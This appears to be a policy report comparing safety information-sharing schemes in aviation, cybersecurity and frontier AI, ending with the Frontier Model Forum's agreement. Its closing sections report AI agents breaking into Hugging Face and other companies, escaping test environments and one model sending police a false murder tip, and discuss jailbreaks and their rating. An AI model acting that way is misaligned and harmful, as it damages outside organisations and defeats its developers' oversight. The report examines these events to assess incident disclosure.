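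Inspectors still did not have the national trends in March 2021, more than ten years after the original deadline, when the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published its second audit. Many also ignored the public data in ASIAS because they had little guidance and could find similar data in other FAA systems. The auditors made three new recommendations: set better priorities for analysis, give inspectors better data, and explain what the public data were for. The FAA again agreed and planned to finish by June 30, 2022, according to Homeland Security Today's *OIG*. As of November 2025, the Inspector General's office still listed the third recommendation as open, although it was the least demanding. It asked the FAA only to decide whether the public data were useful to inspectors and, if so, to tell them how to use the data.

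The FAA takes part in ASIAS, but most of its inspectors do not benefit from the pooled data. Airlines made confidentiality a condition of sharing, and the FAA has been slow to give inspectors even combined results that would not identify the airlines.

### Did pooling make flying safer?

Officials have given ASIAS much credit for US airline safety. In 2018 the transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, wrote that its work with CAST had produced "a remarkable safety record". The usual evidence is an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate, most of which came too early for ASIAS to have caused it.

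Two crashes in 1996, of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800, killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within a decade, and CAST adopted the equivalent goal of an 80% reduction. CAST reported that it had achieved 83% in the fall of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. Bolt Flight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)* instead describes the 83% as a fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. CAST adopted its first measure based on ASIAS data in 2009, so no such measure could have contributed to either reduction.

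Those two versions may not measure the same thing. A fatal accident rate normally counts fatal accidents per flight, while fatality risk can also account for the proportion of people on board who died. Both figures compare an earlier period with a later one, and the choice of periods can change the result a lot when accidents are rare. With the same number of flights in each period, a drop from six fatal accidents to one is a fall of 83%, but a second accident in the later period would make it 67%. A goal set just after two disasters is also easier to meet if the starting period includes them, since such a bad run would probably not have continued.

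CAST may still deserve much of the credit for the improvement in those years. It worked mainly by studying the causes of past accidents and choosing measures that would have prevented them, and it relied far less on confidential airline data then than it did later. Bolt Flight notes that the FAA also attributes part of the improvement to better aircraft technology and new regulations. So the 83% figure is better evidence for government and industry jointly applying the lessons of accidents than for pooling data on near misses.

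Nobody died in a major US passenger airline crash between the Colgan accident in February 2009 and the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, as Daleo notes in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. ASIAS was running for that whole period, but Congress also passed an airline safety law in 2010, and airlines and the FAA adopted new equipment and procedures during the same years. CAST had set a new goal of halving fatality risk between 2010 and 2025, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter* (2011). When most years have no fatal crashes, a single accident can decide whether the industry meets such a goal.

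Researchers would ideally compare airlines in the program with similar ones outside it. But by 2020 hardly any large airlines were outside it, and nonmembers could also adopt CAST's measures. The airlines that joined first may also have already been the most careful.

The number of measures that came out of ASIAS gives a rough idea of its contribution. By the time of the 2013 audit, CAST had identified 76 safety enhancements, five of which (about 7%) resulted from confidential ASIAS data. In its reply, the FAA credited ASIAS with helping it and CAST to adopt 16 major safety initiatives. The two counts may cover different things, and neither shows how many accidents the measures prevented, which could vary greatly from one measure to another.

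Analysts could learn more by measuring each hazard before and after a change. At Denver, for instance, they could compare the number of collision warnings per 10,000 landings before and after the new approach path. ASIAS already collects this kind of data, but outsiders may never see it. The FAA's proposed order would protect information about which airlines adopted a measure, how they did so and what resulted, though the agency could release combined and de-identified summaries.

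### The program in 2026

ASIAS became part of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST) in 2024. The USAST says it was created in response to two recommendations. One was to improve how ASIAS and CAST govern and share safety information, including information from open sources. The other was to bring the separate safety teams for airlines, general aviation, helicopters and drones under one national framework. More than one team can now work on a hazard such as a near-collision between a helicopter and an airliner.

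The FAA had expected to finish adding predictive capabilities in 2025, and that year ASIAS reported that it was beginning to develop and deploy a modernized system. The legal arrangements are also changing. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported the FAA's proposal to protect information members give the new team. Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team a Short Chronicle of Safety* says the final form of those protections is undecided.

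The FAA still has trouble using all its safety data, which come from many sources besides ASIAS. In Univision's *La Administración Federal de Aviación usará IA para tu vuelo*, Jodi Baker, an FAA safety official, recalls spending hours discussing databases that use different names for the same Boeing 737. The agency now uses AI to sort through written incident reports, and its staff check the results. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, told a Senate committee in February that the FAA had ignored statistics that later came to light in accident investigations.

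## How cybersecurity sharing centers work and what they have achieved

Unlike ASIAS, cybersecurity centers mostly pass on threat indicators, such as the address an attack comes from. Members need these quickly, because attackers soon move to new addresses.

### The first centers

The 1998 presidential directive PDD-63 called for ISACs, centers that would gather and analyze information from private firms and pass it to industry and to a threat-assessment unit at the FBI, according to a summary by the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, lists "sanitizing" the information as another task, so firms could expect a center to remove sensitive details before a rival or the FBI saw them.

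Most industries were slow to set up centers. The telecommunications industry turned an existing coordination center into its ISAC in early 2000. Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reports that 19 technology companies announced the fourth center in January 2001. The directive covered eight infrastructure sectors, so at least half of them still had no center more than two and a half years after it was issued. In June 2001, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed as an open question whether firms could and would share information with the federal government.

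### How a warning gets from one bank to the others

Suppose a bank employee clicks a link in an email and types a password into a fake login page. The bank's security staff find the page's address and want to warn other banks, so they submit it to SHARE, the online platform of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing center.

FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* provides for authenticated and, when appropriate, anonymous sharing. Only verified members can submit information, so an outsider can't easily plant a false warning that makes banks block a legitimate payment service. Anonymity lets a bank warn others about a phishing email without revealing that its own employee fell for it. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, where the *CERES Operating Rules* make anonymity central to sharing too. Central banks don't compete for customers, so rivalry can't be the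 only reason organizations want to hide their names.

FS-ISAC's staff then turn submissions into alerts and write analytical reports, sometimes adding information from commercial and government sources. In this case, an analyst might check whether the fake page sits on a legitimate website the attackers have taken over, since blocking the whole site would also cut off its ordinary visitors. The analyst might also notice that two other banks submitted the same address that morning, which would suggest a campaign against the whole sector.

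Every item carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how widely they may share it. The strictest of the five labels, TLP:RED, restricts the information to the people taking part in the exchange, and the loosest, TLP:CLEAR, lets anyone publish it. FS-ISAC forbids members to share red or amber items outside the membership. The *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, the center for retail and hospitality firms, requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing an item more widely than its label allows.

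If the bank marks its warning amber, every other member can block the fake page, but none of them is allowed to warn a retailer whose staff are getting the same emails. The bank may still prefer amber, because the attackers could learn from a public warning that somebody has found them. The labels work only if recipients respect them, since they don't prevent anyone from forwarding a document.

How quickly a bank can act on an alert depends on the alert's format. If it arrives as an ordinary document, someone at each bank has to copy the address into the bank's own systems. Centers and agencies therefore use two common standards. STIX is a language for describing threats in a form that software can read, and TAXII is a method for sending those descriptions between organizations. A bank whose security products support both can load the address into its firewall automatically.

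Many products still don't support the latest versions, according to officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect critical infrastructure. CISA runs its own free exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), whose participants include ISACs. If the bank allowed it, FS-ISAC could send the fake page's address there as well. CISA would hide the source, use software to look for personal information, and have a person review anything the software flagged. It would also attach a score giving its opinion of the indicator, so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones.

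### A center inside the body that enforces the rules

The electricity industry's center, E-ISAC, began in 1999. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs it and also enforces the reliability standards that electric utilities must follow. A utility that reports a break-in to E-ISAC may reveal that it had neglected a required safeguard, and NERC can penalize it for that.

NERC responded by separating the two jobs. Its *E-ISAC Code of Conduct* dates the policy to March 8, 2013, and gives its two principles. E-ISAC staff may not tell enforcement staff, directly or indirectly, about possible violations they come across in their work, and enforcement staff may not seek such information from E-ISAC. Without the second rule, an investigator could press E-ISAC staff for hints, and only the person who answered would have broken the policy. NERC also told Utility Dive, a trade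 publication, that it keeps the two groups of staff apart and has a firewall between their networks.

A commission's report, covered by Utility Dive, called the structure of the industry's sharing channels "an obstacle without an obvious solution". The commission thought E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it were separated from NERC. Utilities have to trust that E-ISAC will not pass what they share to NERC's enforcement staff, and one careless conversation could destroy that trust across the industry.

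The wall also blocks useful information. Suppose 30 utilities told E-ISAC that they found the same security standard impossible to follow. Enforcement staff and the people who write the standards would want to know. But on a strict reading of the policy, even an anonymous summary could indirectly convey information about possible violations. FAA inspectors have a similar problem with ASIAS.

The state and local governments' center, MS-ISAC, has a different weakness because it depended on federal money:

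| | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A member-elected board | NERC | The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit |
| Whom it serves | Financial firms | The electricity industry | State, local, tribal and territorial governments |
| Where its money comes from | Members' dues | Largely NERC | Federal funds until September 2025, now fees and some subsidies from its operator |
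| How it keeps enforcement away | Bars regulators from members' channels, with narrow exceptions | Separates its staff from NERC's enforcement staff | Has an operator with no enforcement powers |

### What happened when MS-ISAC lost its federal money

MS-ISAC dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal support in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). Its free services included a security operations center, which few small towns could afford on their own. The center's staff monitor members' networks for attacks.

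CISA announced a $10 million funding cut in March 2025 and let its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, expire that September. The cut comes to about $540 for each of the 18,574 organizations that belonged to MS-ISAC when the agreement ended. MS-ISAC had introduced paid membership in June, and the Center for Internet Security subsidized it in the meantime, spending roughly $1 million a month in 2025.

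Cybersecurity Dive reports that membership had fallen by about 70% to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their membership as a result. Kentucky decided membership was not worth the price. Connecticut found the money but wasn't sure it could do so again. John Gilligan, the operator's chief executive, considered keeping almost half of the states at such short notice a "huge success".

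A state can protect its towns by buying membership for all of them, and fifteen states have done so. This added 2,895 organizations, more than half of the remaining membership. The center also has 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, but only 254 of them get free or discounted membership. The towns least able to afford membership would probably also have the most trouble replacing what they lose without it.

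Gilligan says the quality of the center's threat information has not suffered. It still collects data from about 400,000 security devices on members' computers and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and both figures have fallen only slightly. The operator, the Center for Internet Security, acknowledges in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that staff cuts hurt its analysis at first but maintains that automation made up for them.

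That is plausible, since a few large members may supply most of the data while thousands of small ones mainly receive alerts. But the data may have held up only because many nonpaying members were still connected. By June, thousands of localities had neither canceled nor started paying, and the center had begun removing them only in May, starting with those that used few of its services. The effect on the shared data will be clearer once the rest have gone.

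CISA says it is moving to supporting states and localities directly, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025). The administration has also cut CISA's staff and programs heavily, so some local officials doubt they can rely on it. Governments can now use a federal cybersecurity grant to pay for MS-ISAC membership. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring direct federal funding for MS-ISAC. His bill would provide $50 million a year from fiscal year 2027, five times the amount CISA cut, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*.

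### What the audits of Automated Indicator Sharing measured

ISACs publish little about how much each member contributes. The best long series of figures comes from AIS, CISA's exchange, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires inspectors general to review federal sharing every two years. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025), in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives these totals:

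| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

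Participation fell by about 65% between 2020 and 2024. The first part of the decline was due partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data, according to an earlier audit reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. CISA began work on a strategy in September 2024, but the inspector general still found its outreach inadequate a year later.

The number of indicators varies far more than the number of participants. In 2022 participation fell by 10% and the volume of indicators by 92%, because one federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators left the program. In 2024 participation rose by 19% and the volume almost tenfold, mainly because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March. The platform passes on indicators from its own customers, so it may represent many organizations, but the program would lose most of its data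 if the platform left.

Even the tenfold rise is partly due to how AIS counts indicators. AIS keeps separate collections for federal agencies, for all participants, and for firms that have signed a further agreement, and its yearly totals are the sum of all three. In 2024 the new platform supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the collection for all participants. That is about 4.4 million indicators in each, so they are very likely the same indicators counted twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40% more than in 2023.

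AIS had its highest volume in 2020, but an audit of 2019 and 2020 found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants have since told CISA that they can cope with the volume but struggle to pick out what matters to their sector. Some of their security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators. If a hospital's firewall could hold 50,000, for example, its staff would have to choose about 1% of a collection of 5 million, and without good labels they would have to guess which ones were relevant.

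In the 2025 review, the inspector general also asked 135 participants for their opinions of AIS. Ten (7%) replied, all private organizations, and those interviewed found AIS useful and effective. This is very weak evidence, because so few replied and organizations that had stopped paying attention to AIS were probably less likely to answer.

CISA judged another of its channels more harshly. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure firms. In 2024 it shared none, having concluded that they cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". Classified information costs more to protect than information in a free feed, and fewer people can use it.

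AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per organization protected, since an ISAC counts as one participant and can pass indicators on to its members. CISA told the auditors that it would decide by June 30, 2026, whether to keep AIS in the long term if the 2015 act lapsed.

A government agency runs AIS with public money and charges no membership fee, but the program depends heavily on a few contributors. The agency can't make anyone contribute, so these audits are evidence about voluntary sharing under government management. They provide little evidence of what an agency could collect by requiring reports.

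### Measuring whether members lose less

The number of participants and the number of indicators shared don't measure how many attacks a center prevents. One bank might load 10,000 addresses and gain nothing because the attackers had already dropped them all, while another might avoid a theft of millions by loading a single address.

Comparing members with nonmembers would not show how well a center works either. Large banks have more reason to join and also attract more attacks. With alerts describing what to look for, members may find intrusions that other firms overlook, so the center's help could make their records look worse. But firms that join may already take security more seriously, which would make the center look more effective than it is. Insurers consider ISAC membership when they assess local governments, but they may only be treating it as a sign of a careful organization.

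Researchers could learn more from MS-ISAC's loss of members. Nearly 500 local bodies in Washington State lost access because of the state's budget, not because they had just been attacked or had improved their own defenses. Researchers could compare them with similar bodies in the 15 states that pay for everyone, using the number of days each had to shut down services before and after the change. They would have to allow for other security cuts in states that were short of money. Shutdowns would be a better measure than detected intrusions, because a town that no longer receives alerts may detect fewer attacks while suffering more.

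### Why attackers' addresses are easier to share than firms' own failures

An indicator describes something an attacker did. When the bank in the example shares the address of the fake login page, it can leave out its own name and every other bank can still block the page. The address doesn't reveal how the bank defends itself. It also stops being useful within days or weeks, so the bank has little reason to withhold it.

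Suppose the bank instead wanted to share what went wrong on its side. The attackers used the stolen password to reach customer records because the bank had not required a second form of identification, and nobody noticed for three months. Other banks could learn far more from this, since they may have the same weakness and could fix it before an attacker tries to exploit it. But to use the lesson, they need to know what kind of system it was, who was responsible for watching it and why no alarm went off. The more of these details the bank includes, the easier it is for customers, lawyers and regulators to work out which bank it was, even if it leaves out its name.

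A center can collect a lot without asking members about their own mistakes. E-ISAC's guide for utilities (2026) asks them to report events such as drones near their facilities, threats against staff, cut wires and gunfire, which are mostly the acts of outsiders. The separation between E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff is meant for the other reports, because a utility takes a greater risk when it describes its own lapse.

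Government agencies also hold back information, even though they have no shareholders and few competitors. CISA officials told the inspector general that federal organizations tend to be reluctant to share data about their own cybersecurity incidents through automated connections. Some agencies share indicators only with other agencies, and others say they have nothing new to offer. So removing commercial rivalry would probably not be enough to make organizations open about their failures.

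Sharing centers can share accounts of failures. FS-ISAC's license agreement also covers incidents, vulnerabilities and the solutions members found. But software can exchange millions of addresses with little human effort, while someone has to write an account of a failure, get a lawyer to approve it and answer questions about it. A center that judges itself by the number of items it shares will therefore tend to collect addresses. Like the ten firms that reported only outside attacks, its members could end up knowing a great deal about attackers but little about why attacks succeed.

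### The proposed center for AI

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence (AI-ISAC) to promote the sharing of information about AI security threats. DHS would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, objected to creating a new center and favored using existing ones. That would save time, since banks and utilities already have agreements and trusted contacts there. But an attack on an AI model may concern every sector that uses the model, and a developer would rather report it once than to many centers.

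In February 2026, more than six months after the plan came out, the government had still not decided what form the center would take. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the proposal a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and said he knew of no launch date. He said officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership and did not want to duplicate what private firms already had.

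In the meantime, a private body had taken the name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the opening of an AI-ISAC in Florida that October. Four months later, Andersen was still describing the government's center as undecided, so the Florida launch had evidently not settled whether the government would create its own.

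The administration has moved faster on the narrower problem of software weaknesses found by AI. Advanced models can find many, and officials worry that attackers will use the models to exploit these weaknesses before anyone repairs them. In July 2026 the White House said it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share what the models find and avoid duplicating work, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

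Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps software makers distribute fixes, and participation is voluntary. It can handle a flaw that a model finds in a hospital's software, but if a model deceives its developer during a test, there may be no software flaw to report, and the developer would have to take the finding elsewhere.

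A White House AI task force has since begun to discuss incidents caused by AI systems themselves. At a meeting on November 12, its vice chair, Emil Michael, talked about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, utilities and other critical firms could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CISA, which has years of experience with those firms, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said the group could struggle without CISA.

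## What Frontier Model Forum members share, and what is known of the results

Six developers were already exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) while the US government was still deciding what form its AI center should take. Like the banks in FS-ISAC, they can warn one another about attackers and methods of attack. They can also share evidence that one of their own products has become dangerous, which has no close equivalent at a bank.

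### What the members agreed to

The FMF announced the agreement, signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on March 28, 2025. The firms' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF had also tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users. This carried little risk because both firms had chosen to publish the information anyway.

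The agreement goes further and lets members exchange information they would rather not publish. It has to fall into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could make a model unsafe or stop it from working as intended, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they do it;
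- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The information must also concern risks particular to the most advanced AI. An ordinary phishing email sent to an OpenAI employee would belong with a cybersecurity center instead. The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the technical teams who can use it.

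Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These limits are the most visible protection for a firm's trade secrets. The FMF says its legal and technical systems also protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it has said little publicly about how.

### How a new jailbreak would reach the other members

If a researcher at a member firm found a prompt that got the firm's model to write working malware, the prompt would fall within the agreement's scope, because jailbreaks are the FMF's first example of a vulnerability and advanced cyberattacks are among the risks the agreement is meant to address. A prompt that only made the model swear would be outside the scope.

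The firm then decides whether and when to share the prompt, since the agreement is voluntary and the FMF has announced no deadline. The firm may want to fix its own model first, which is reasonable if the fix takes a day, but if it takes two months, the prompt may keep working on the other five firms' models throughout.

If the firm does share, it can send the prompt itself through the FMF's confidential channel, so the recipients can try it on their own models. The nine permitted uses would let them do a lot with it (the examples are illustrations, not cases the FMF has reported):

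| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Watch for criminals who trade the prompt |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train the model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the prompt spreads online |
| Model evaluations | Add the prompt to the tests it runs before a release |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block the prompt |
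| Safety research | Study why the same trick works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on which models need stronger filters |
| Monitoring and detection | Search its logs for users who have already tried the prompt |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness elsewhere in its own systems |

Safety uses of shared information are hard to separate from commercial ones in practice. While studying a shared jailbreak, a recipient might learn why its own model refuses so many harmless requests and fix that too, which would please customers. The rules allow only safety uses, but the other members could hardly tell why the firm changed its model.

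Recipients also need to know how urgent the problem is. In November 2026 the FMF released a method for rating cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likened it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Assessors consider how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A prompt that anyone can paste in to get working malware would rate far above one that takes an expert days of work and yields little of practical use.

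The method came 20 months after the agreement. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, says that until now "there hasn't been an agreed-upon methodology" for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic had earlier drafted a severity scale with outside partners, but without a scale common to all members, one firm could have rated a jailbreak critical while another rated it minor. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it will take public comments until December 21, 2026. Five of the six members endorsed the method in the announcement. Meta did not, though it may have helped write the method or may use it anyway.

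### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has made two public statements about results. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, the FMF called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across the member firms.

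Outsiders can't check much of this. The FMF has not published the agreement, so they don't know whether it requires members to share information or penalizes those that don't. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, calls it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests that it does neither. The FMF also has not said how many jailbreaks members have shared, which firms supplied them, how long those firms waited to share them or what firms changed as a result. The FMF could truthfully report that its members had shared information even if one firm had supplied all of it and five had only received it.

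Keeping some of this secret makes sense because a published jailbreak would help attackers. In March 2025 the FMF proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts and for the firm alone. But a yearly count of jailbreaks shared, or of firms that contributed at least one, would not help attackers. The US government publishes such figures for its own threat exchange, and auditors used them to discover that it relied on a few contributors. Nobody outside the FMF has similar power to examine its exchange.

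The FMF is also a small organization. It took in $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs. The FMF therefore has few resources to check what the firms' engineers send, though the engineers can still exchange useful information.

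A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, an outside AI safety research organization, gives a rough idea of how well members protect their models. FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300. Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then, while xAI had never joined the FMF.

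A single comparison can't show that the exchange failed. Gemini might have been even weaker without it, and the stronger models were not secure either. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. The same article says research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques anyone could look up. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defenses that some developers already use. Where the attacks are public and rivals already run the defenses, a firm's weak safeguards probably have more to do with how much it is willing to spend on them than with a lack of shared information.

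### Sharing to stop rivals from copying models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three firms were sharing information through the FMF to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, a use that the FMF's announcements had not mentioned. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes this as an announcement by the three firms. But the Hindustan Times account relies on unnamed sources and confirmation from only OpenAI. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

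The copying works through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which usually costs much less than building an equally good model from scratch. AI firms do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They call it adversarial distillation when a rival does it without permission, which breaks their terms of service.

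Pooling information would help firms detect attempts to copy their models. Someone trying to do this could spread questions across thousands of accounts at three firms so that none of the firms sees a suspicious volume. If the firms compared payment details or network addresses, they might find that the same customer was behind all the accounts.

The FMF presents copying as a security problem. The *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in June, argues that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use the copied abilities to attack the United States, and once a developer releases a copy openly, criminals can use it with no filter to stop them. On this view, a warning about a copier protects the public much as a warning about a jailbreak does.

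The firms also have a lot of money at stake. Most Chinese developers let people download and run their models freely, which makes them cheaper than the American firms' paid services. US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the estimate. In a partly commercial complaint to Congress, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American labs had built. The three firms have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying, so it's hard to judge the size of either the security threat or the lost business.

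Members might issue the same warning out of concern for safety, to protect sales, or both, but these motives would sometimes lead them to act differently. If safety came first, they would care most about copies released without safeguards, whoever made them, American or Chinese. If they were mainly protecting sales, they would also target a careful rival that copied a model and added good safeguards of its own. Anthropic said this year that the threat "extends beyond any single company or region", but the firms' public accusations have so far concerned Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic named in February.

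The agreement's wording allows either reading. Copying could count as a threat, since that category includes unauthorized access to models, and members may use shared information to improve their monitoring. But they may do so only "for safety and security purposes", and blocking a copier protects revenue even when the aim is safety. Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this sharing, according to the Hindustan Times' sources, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on distillation in particular. FDD, which favors the effort, thinks it needs more explicit government oversight to grow.

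Rival firms can easily share information about copying, because a copier harms several members at once and a firm that reports one doesn't have to admit a mistake. Cooperation against DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that members would be equally open about their own failures.

### The agent break-ins as a test

In the break-ins of 2026, the members' own models did the damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it soon became clear that they weren't the only ones. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many such cases, among them these four:

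| What the AI did | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May | September 18 | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
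| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | July 18 | October 9 | Anthropic |

The Australian case took 98 days to become public and the Gemini case at least 110. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations, and Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* points out that many of the models involved in such attacks had their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off for testing. Ordinary users would therefore probably not have seen the same behavior.

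None of the FMF's three categories was clearly written for a firm that loses control of its own model. The threat category concerns attacks on AI models, but in this case the models were the attackers. The vulnerability category might cover a model's tendency to leave its test environment, but whether it covers a badly configured network around the model is less clear. The capabilities of concern category fits best, because its examples include cyberattacks and autonomy. Under that category, OpenAI could have told the other members that its model was able to escape by finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw.

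But a report about the model's abilities could leave out what other firms most needed to prevent a repeat, such as how OpenAI had set up the test and why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Members could probably share those details too, since the permitted uses include finding security gaps in a firm's own systems, and the FMF's May 2026 brief lists loss of control among the risks that call for better information. As far as outsiders know, though, the agreement doesn't require members to give a frank account of a break-in.

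There is no public evidence that members used the exchange to share news of any break-in before the public heard of it. GovAI credits independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms' own disclosures and the companies that agents broke into with bringing the incidents to light. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three updates, the latest from May 2026. Members may have warned one another in private, and the FMF would have had to keep those warnings confidential, so the lack of public evidence proves little.

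OpenAI's models had been misbehaving on the company's servers for two months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Understanding AI, and Gemini hacked three companies in May. At least two members therefore probably had relevant evidence in their logs by early June. On June 4, Meserole told the House subcommittee about the risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and his written testimony dealt mainly with malicious users and copying. The other firms reported their own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

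Perhaps nobody at OpenAI or Google had read the logs closely enough, in which case the firms had nothing to share and the failure was in their monitoring. Or they may have noticed and kept quiet, or sent a warning that the other members ignored. Public information doesn't show which of these happened, but in any of these cases the exchange didn't give the members an effective early warning.

A pool should reveal this sort of problem, because several of the cases involved the same contractor. The startup Irregular was running the tests in which Gemini and Meta's model attacked other companies. Its spokesperson said the Meta case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A firm with one strange test result could easily have blamed its own mistake, but anyone who saw the results from all three firms would have had a reason to call Irregular. Irregular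 was well placed to make the connection itself, though it probably owed each client confidentiality, and it is not a member of the FMF.

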